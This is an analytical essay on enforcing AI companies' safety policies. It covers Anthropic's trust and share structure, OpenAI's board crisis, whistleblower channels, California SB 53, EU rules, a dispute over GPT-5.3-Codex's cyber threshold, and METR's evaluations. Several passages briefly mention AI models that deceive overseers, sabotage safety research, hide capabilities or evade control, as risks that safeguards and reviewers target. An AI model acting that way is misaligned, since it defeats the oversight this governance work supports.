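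A good score for a promise is also weak evidence that the company keeps it. xAI had one of the highest scores, 75%, for promising to publish information about risk, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, according to the same study.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their policies while the researchers were working, and both weakened some of the wording without a clear justification.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
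|---|---|---|
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a threat | Would notify them "immediately" | "may notify" them |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | Outside testers may see unredacted publications |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
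| Google DeepMind: revising a safety case | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |

The deletion of "2x" matters more than it may appear to, because outsiders no longer have a number they can hold Google DeepMind to, as METR had with Anthropic. xAI also changed its policy at an awkward time. Its draft set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published the month after Grok 4 came out, omitted those thresholds. A company may simplify a public document while improving what it does in private, but outsiders can't tell whether that happened without a record of the company's reasons.

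Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents that the companies had published before the end of 2024 showing they had met each one. Two people independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

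The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no full marks it could not have exceeded 20.8%.) Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, for example by including those teams' assessments in the steps before a launch. OpenAI did not earn that point, and it overrode its testers on GPT-4o four months after the study period ended.

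A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, though the company may still have acted. The companies had never promised to publish proof, except on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce them and so passed automatically. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a model had the required approval before people used it, so the test in India could not have lowered any company's score.

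### Hidden failures and delayed launches

The public record is skewed towards companies that disclose their failures. Anthropic's four shortfalls are known because Anthropic published them, and OpenAI wrote the most detailed account of its own mistake with GPT-4o. Anthropic's written standard and public changelog made it possible for critics to object to the narrower ASL-3 standard. Of the sixteen companies Wang and colleagues studied, Anthropic was the only one for which they found evidence of an insider-threat programme. A company with no written rule about insiders can't be caught relaxing one, so ranking companies by their known failures favours those that disclose less.

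Successful delays are even harder to see, because outsiders cannot examine a model that stays inside the company, but some are on record. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make it safer. Microsoft's test in India took place during that wait. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, saying that the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model in early August and reported that even a version it had deliberately trained for misuse had not reached the company's High threshold for biology or hacking. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training on safety grounds, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only afterwards.

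These cases show that safety concerns sometimes delay a valuable product, but not how often. Companies also have a motive to describe ordinary delays as caution. OpenAI had already postponed the same open-weight model in June for reasons unrelated to safety. The July delay is more convincing as a safety decision because OpenAI published the results of tests that were directly relevant to the danger it had cited.

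The engineers who argued about Challenger were also missing cases, because they looked only at flights with seal damage and saw no clear link with temperature. The link became obvious when the presidential commission added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only three of the twenty at 19°C or above. To learn what makes a release procedure work, researchers would need to compare bad launches with good ones and with launches that somebody stopped. Companies could make this possible by keeping a record of every release review, including who objected, how much time the testers had, and whether the launch date moved.

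## Boards, trusts and employees as enforcers

If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a model that the company's policy required it to hold back, he would need the agreement of the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the officer agreed, only the board, the trust that chooses most of the board, or the staff could still enforce the policy from inside the company.

### Anthropic's board and the trust behind it

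Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference this makes. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered how the sale would affect everyone else.

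They could also have considered it and sold anyway. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this kind of gap as the reason for adding a trust, since the legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. Directors also have broad freedom to decide what counts as a benefit. In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assesses itself against five goals based on its own definition of success, though the trust adds a closing commentary.

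The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats and, in October 2026, had four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the chief executive can't replace them with more sympathetic people.

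Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, describes five classes of shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds some details about how they work.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
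| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

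The founders can't outvote the trust when it chooses its directors, but the trust has no vote on general matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. So the trust cannot stop a release itself unless marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. It can replace directors who let the chief executive break a rule, and the new directors can replace the chief executive. But the trust usually hears about a release after the executives have approved it, and the public might have been using the model for weeks by the time new directors met. This makes the trust a better check on a chief executive who keeps breaking the rules than on a single bad launch.

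The trust also has to use its powers. Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to choose four of the directors. One of those four seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' three included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Dario Amodei had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least five months, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had not done so. Before Kreps resigned, all four seats had been filled only since April, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined. When the board dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, the trust had chosen at most half of the directors.

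### Who can overrule the trust

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the original design let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe for investors. The required majority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, this failsafe has moved from investors to people who work at the company. That protects the trust from shareholders who want faster profits, but protects it less from a popular chief executive, who is also a founder and could ask his colleagues for support. To overrule the trust, he would still need most of the founders and, apparently, the staff to back him.

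The founders' special share gives them far more power than their investment would. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figures. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, so a deadlock lets the other shareholders decide. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

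Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed who could put pressure on its board. Until then, one group of investors chose a director, and the founders had no extra votes, as The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported. Now the trust and the founders elect every director between them. Other shareholders who think the company is too careful or too reckless can sell their shares, but they can't vote the directors out.

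The founders still have money at stake. The Associated Press reported an offering price of $83 in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave about $4 billion.

The listing also made the structure easier to inspect. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described a trust that could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Anthropic then published the trust agreement with the prospectus. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee whose two members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills. But because the trust controls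 most of the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI, so they depend on others to tell them whether a risk assessment is sound. Anthropic partly addressed this on 29 April 2026, when it committed to briefing the trust regularly and let it request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The trust can also decide on its own that Anthropic has cut too much from a report's public version. If the report covers a model that can automate AI research, that decision makes a full outside review mandatory, even if the chief executive thinks the cuts were minor.

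The power to request a review may be the trust's most useful power in a dispute with management, because trustees who doubt a report can get an expert opinion without dismissing anyone. But a review doesn't delay a release, and one that the trust requests may be private.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023, the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The board had no duty to maximise profit, and OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors used the board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

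Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of those four directors left the board.

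The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with almost nobody left to build its models. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

What the episode shows about safety rules is less clear. The directors never gave the staff a detailed reason for the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, and that the cause was a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Safety was still relevant, because Helen Toner, one of the directors, has said that inaccurate information from Altman made it impossible to oversee the company's safety processes. But the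 employees did not have to choose between Altman and a rule he had broken.

The employees might have chosen differently if the board had been able to point to a published rule, a failed test and a launch that went ahead anyway. A written safety policy could help a board even if no court would enforce it, because it gives the directors a reason that employees can check. A formal power still fails if the staff and investors it depends on can leave or refuse to cooperate.

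Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the following months, though other factors may have contributed. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told the magazine that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it harmed Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

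Fried worries that people with a mission and no money at stake may be careless with other people's money. Unilever's response in 2022 suggests the opposite worry, that even a mission board powerful enough to make investors uncomfortable can lose to whoever controls the assets. Unilever sold the Israeli business over the independent board's objections, and the local company that bought it went on selling the ice cream.

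### OpenAI's board since 2025

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares but kept the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold most of the rest.

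OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Under the agreement with Delaware, it can require further safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' financial interests.

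OpenAI's release procedure weakens the committee by not requiring anyone to bring a launch to it first. The two boards also had nearly the same members when the agreement took effect. The exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who sat on the foundation's board but only observed the company's. Most of the people who would have to overrule the company for the foundation's sake therefore also sat on the company's board. If they halted a valuable release, they could face the same threat as in 2023, from a much larger staff with far more valuable shares.

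### Reporting a breach from inside

Employees can also enforce a rule by reporting breaches of it. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its safety policy, anonymously if they wish, to any of several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct what it finds and protect staff from retaliation for reporting. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company found baseless. If the company substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

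In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This can help, for example, a junior engineer who is unsure whether a skipped test is serious and is reluctant to start an investigation to find out.

If a report is about the officer, at least one of its recipients must be a board member. The policy doesn't require this for reports about the chief executive, and the alternative executive presumably works for him. An employee who thought Amodei was breaking the policy might therefore have to complain to one of his subordinates, and rely on the quarterly update for the complaint to reach the board.

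AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the channel is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covers only suspected breaches of the safety policy. This limit is significant because the safety policy now leaves so much to the executives' judgement. An employee can report that executives approved a release without reading the internal criticism, but if the executives read it and then made a reckless decision, there may be no breach to report.

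Staff also need to know enough to notice a problem. Anthropic used to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all regular staff, but since July 2026 it has been required to share them with only 200 or more, while other staff see a lightly redacted version. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. The policy still depends on these readers to object if the public version leaves out too much. In the August report, the public estimate of the speed-up in AI progress was more reassuring than the private one, and at least 200 employees should have been able to compare the two. Some may have objected internally, but it was METR that pointed out the problem in public.

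### Leaving and speaking

An employee whose concerns go unaddressed inside the company can resign and speak publicly, unless a contract forbids it. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

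Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that summer that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, though it had never tied them to earned shares. It now promises not to impose such terms on candidates or on current or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone who signs an agreement with such a clause may still raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause exists.

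This promise doesn't release anyone from confidentiality. A former employee may say that a model is dangerous, but the test results that would prove it probably still belong to the company. In November 2026, Axios reported on employees' fears about models their companies had not released. Such fears are worth taking seriously because employees are often the only people outside management who have used these models, but secrecy makes it hard for them to show why they are afraid.

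### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

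The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. An AI company needs rules about what staff may send outside, because a leaked attack method or security weakness could do harm even if the leaker meant well. But a company can also enforce such rules strictly against critics and loosely against everyone else. Judging between the accounts would require knowing what the researchers sent, what OpenAI had authorised METR to see, and how it had treated people who broke the same rules for ordinary business reasons. An independent reviewer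 could examine all this without publishing any secrets. Without such a review, employees have to decide for themselves how risky it is to speak to an evaluator.

The dismissals could discourage dissent even if they were justified. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how a small change in a few people can determine what a crowd does. Suppose 100 researchers all think a launch breaks the rules. The first will object whatever happens, the second will object if one person already has, the third if two people have, and so on, so all 100 end up objecting. But if the second researcher now waits for two objectors, the first remains alone, although the other 98 are as willing to speak as before. A company that frightens only its boldest critics may therefore silence many more people, whether or not it means to.

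### Whether staff are the strongest check

Employees could enforce a safety policy because a company can't build or launch a model without them. OpenAI's staff showed this power in 2023 when they defeated the board within five days, but they used it to restore the chief executive, and many of them stood to gain financially from his return.

Pressure from employees has also restrained Google. In 2018, thousands of its staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise almost seven years later, in February 2025, when too few people were able or willing to defend it.

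Resigning one at a time is much less effective. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman distinguishes leaving a declining organisation from staying to complain, and argues that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Their departure serves as a warning, but the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. When the leaders of OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI left in 2024, the company disbanded the team. Anthropic's new employee shares add a small penalty for leaving, since Rijo reports that staff who join a rival lose their voting stock. It is reasonable to deny a competitor's employees a vote, but the rule also means that a researcher who moves to a rival in protest loses a vote on the company's protections.

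Shares can discourage employees from quitting on principle or make it easier. An employee due to receive 20,000 shares over the next few years would normally lose them by quitting. At Anthropic's offering price, they would be worth about $1.7 million. A colleague who has already earned the same number can eventually sell them on the stock market and afford to quit, so the listing probably makes it easier for long-serving staff to resign. But everyone who stays can also see the share price each day and be reminded that a delayed launch might reduce their savings.

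On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies acted together without resigning. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Because the signatories worked for competing companies, they could ask for a limit on all of those companies, and none had to ask for one that would put only their own employer at a disadvantage. Amodei called for a slowdown about six weeks later, and the leaders of three rivals agreed. The letter may have made that easier, although executives had other reasons to worry by then. Asking a government for new rules is much less risky than refusing to work on a particular launch, so the letter doesn't show how many signatories would refuse.

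Employees who refuse to work can stop a launch only if the company needs them. One way for Anthropic to meet its research threshold is to have models that could replace all its researchers. A company with such models could continue after losing most of its researchers, so its employees might have the least power over releases when its models are most dangerous.

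## Law and outside reviewers as enforcers

A court's power over a company doesn't depend on who builds the models, as employees' power does. But legislators usually know less than the companies about which tests and safeguards will make sense in a year. California dealt with this by letting companies write their own rules and making it illegal to break them.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring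 more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The legislature set no thresholds and specified no safeguards, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. But any promise it does make becomes a legal duty, and a judge can overrule the company's interpretation of it.

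A company can still change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it could loosen a rule and release a model under the looser rule before publishing either. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

SB 53 is stricter about late documents. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of the extent of outsiders' involvement in them, by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a company might still call a release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that exemption would be hard to claim for a product that anyone can use for free.

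The law also leaves out dangers from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something other than an AI model of this kind. A company therefore can't use this exemption just because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help. Anthropic made the same distinction in its 2023 policy.

Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's public estimate of "less than 2" in August 2026 would probably qualify for this exception, although one could argue that leaving out the private doubts was unreasonable.

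SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking this law or creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, they may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, so a researcher who takes a concern to METR can't rely on this protection. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them.

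Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, down from $10 million in the earlier draft. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, according to PolicyRisk, although the law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can bring their own cases. A $1 million fine will not deter a company from launching if a delay would cost it $50 million, even if it is certain to pay the fine. The law therefore depends heavily on the embarrassment of a public case and on what the attorney general might uncover.

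### New York and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has largely followed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

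The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever their own policies say. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it promise to write a framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also normally use independent outside evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the act still applies to both.

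| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | In force; the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
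| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. So a vague framework is a much weaker defence in Europe than in California, at least on paper.

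### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was more guarded in the system card, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but would treat the model as though it had.

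The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards at this level against a model going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

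OpenAI had added other safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and using automated monitors that send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. These measures are mainly meant to stop malicious users. They would do less about a model that misbehaves without being asked to, which was the subject of the complaint.

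OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High ability in hacking "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

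The timing makes this defence less convincing. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI complied. If the report changed the meaning, OpenAI loosened its rule on the day it needed to, and owed the public an amended framework and a justification within 30 days. The model's lack of autonomy is also disputable, since the system card describes it as able to take on "long-running tasks". But according to the card, users can steer the model while it works, so these tasks may not count as working alone.

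SB 53 makes an exception for honest and reasonable statements, but not for a failure to follow the framework. An honest misreading by OpenAI might reduce the fine without excusing the violation. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any action over the release, and the Midas Project cannot itself sue for the penalty.

In July, the group's founder, Tyler Johnson, told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, models OpenAI was using internally had reached the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, read it the same way and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. About five weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Outsiders can evidently apply a company's framework to an incident if they hear about the incident and the framework is specific enough.

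### The incentive to promise less

If OpenAI had paid a fine over GPT-5.3-Codex, lawyers at every AI company would have had a reason to remove specific promises from its safety policy. Suppose one company promises six weeks of outside testing and another promises "appropriate testing". If both stop after five weeks, only the first has clearly broken the law, although both models have had the same tests. Google DeepMind and xAI had already made some of their wording vaguer in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so companies also have other reasons for doing this.

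A company can also keep its more ambitious policy separate from the one it files to satisfy the law. In February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and wrote that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Anthropic has a legitimate reason to separate them, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently. But if only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could break its better-known policy without breaking the law. A court might not accept that distinction, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, which also fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy.

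Legislators could discourage vagueness in several ways.

| Remedy | How it would help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content set by law | Every framework would need, say, a measurable trigger, a fixed response and a named decision-maker | Companies may write only the minimum, and the minimum can become outdated |
| A regulator that judges whether a framework is adequate | A company could not comply by promising almost nothing | The regulator needs scarce expertise and could be too lenient |
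| Notice before a rule becomes looser | A company could not drop a rule during launch week | Companies may avoid strict rules that they can't quickly undo |
| Smaller fines for breaches that a company reports itself | Precise rules would be less risky to write | A company might treat the smaller fine as the price of a launch |

Raising the fines alone would probably make the problem worse, because it would increase the penalty for breaking a precise promise without requiring anyone to make one. The most direct remedy is to require minimum content. The legislature could require each company to choose its own numbers rather than set them in law, where they would soon be out of date. If the law also required a notice period, companies could still set an easy threshold, but they would have to do so openly and in advance.

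### Investors and customers

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, securities law became another way to hold it to its statements about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus contains a materially false statement or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but to sue over a misleading interview or blog post, they generally have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

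This may explain why Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its motives aren't public, but a misleading omission could cost it more in the prospectus than anywhere else.

Investors have a much weaker claim if a policy only expresses hopes. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its standards of conduct. Shareholders sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting its ethics code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and is not a promise that everyone will obey it. An AI company could make the same argument about goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Its defense would be weaker if it had told investors that a specific model had passed a specific test when the model had failed.

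Securities law protects investors' money rather than public safety. If a company breaks its policy by releasing a dangerous model and its share price rises, investors have no loss to recover, even though the public may be in more danger.

Consumer-protection law covers promises to customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and it has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to those customers was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

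The Gateway case fits Scanlon's view that only the people who received an assurance can release a company from it. Someone who subscribed to Claude because of Anthropic's pause commitment would find it harder to make a claim, because they can cancel, whereas Gateway's customers couldn't take back the information they had handed over.

A settlement can also bind a company to rules that, unlike its own policies, it can't change by itself. Facebook agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. A similar order on model releases would be much harder to escape than a safety policy, but the FTC would first need a case in which the company had deceived consumers or treated them unfairly.

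### Who may review Anthropic

Courts and regulators need somebody to tell them what happened inside a company. Anthropic's annual check of its procedures doesn't cover the quality of its risk assessments, which take more expertise to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic set standards for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. These reviewers need significant experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should also have reasons to be candid, so their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

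Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether Anthropic has removed too much from the public version.

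Anthropic has since begun to let evaluators work inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first in September. Accenture will attack new models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If Anthropic spread that amount evenly, it would spend the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation about every two days.

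Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the managers responsible for this contract may be less willing to risk losing it. There are no common standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

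In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

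### What METR could publish

METR published two assessments of Anthropic within about two weeks, and the one with more access left out far more evidence.

| | Misalignment review, 20 October | AI research assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Internal data over eleven weeks, plus about fifteen interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part of it | To redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
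| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

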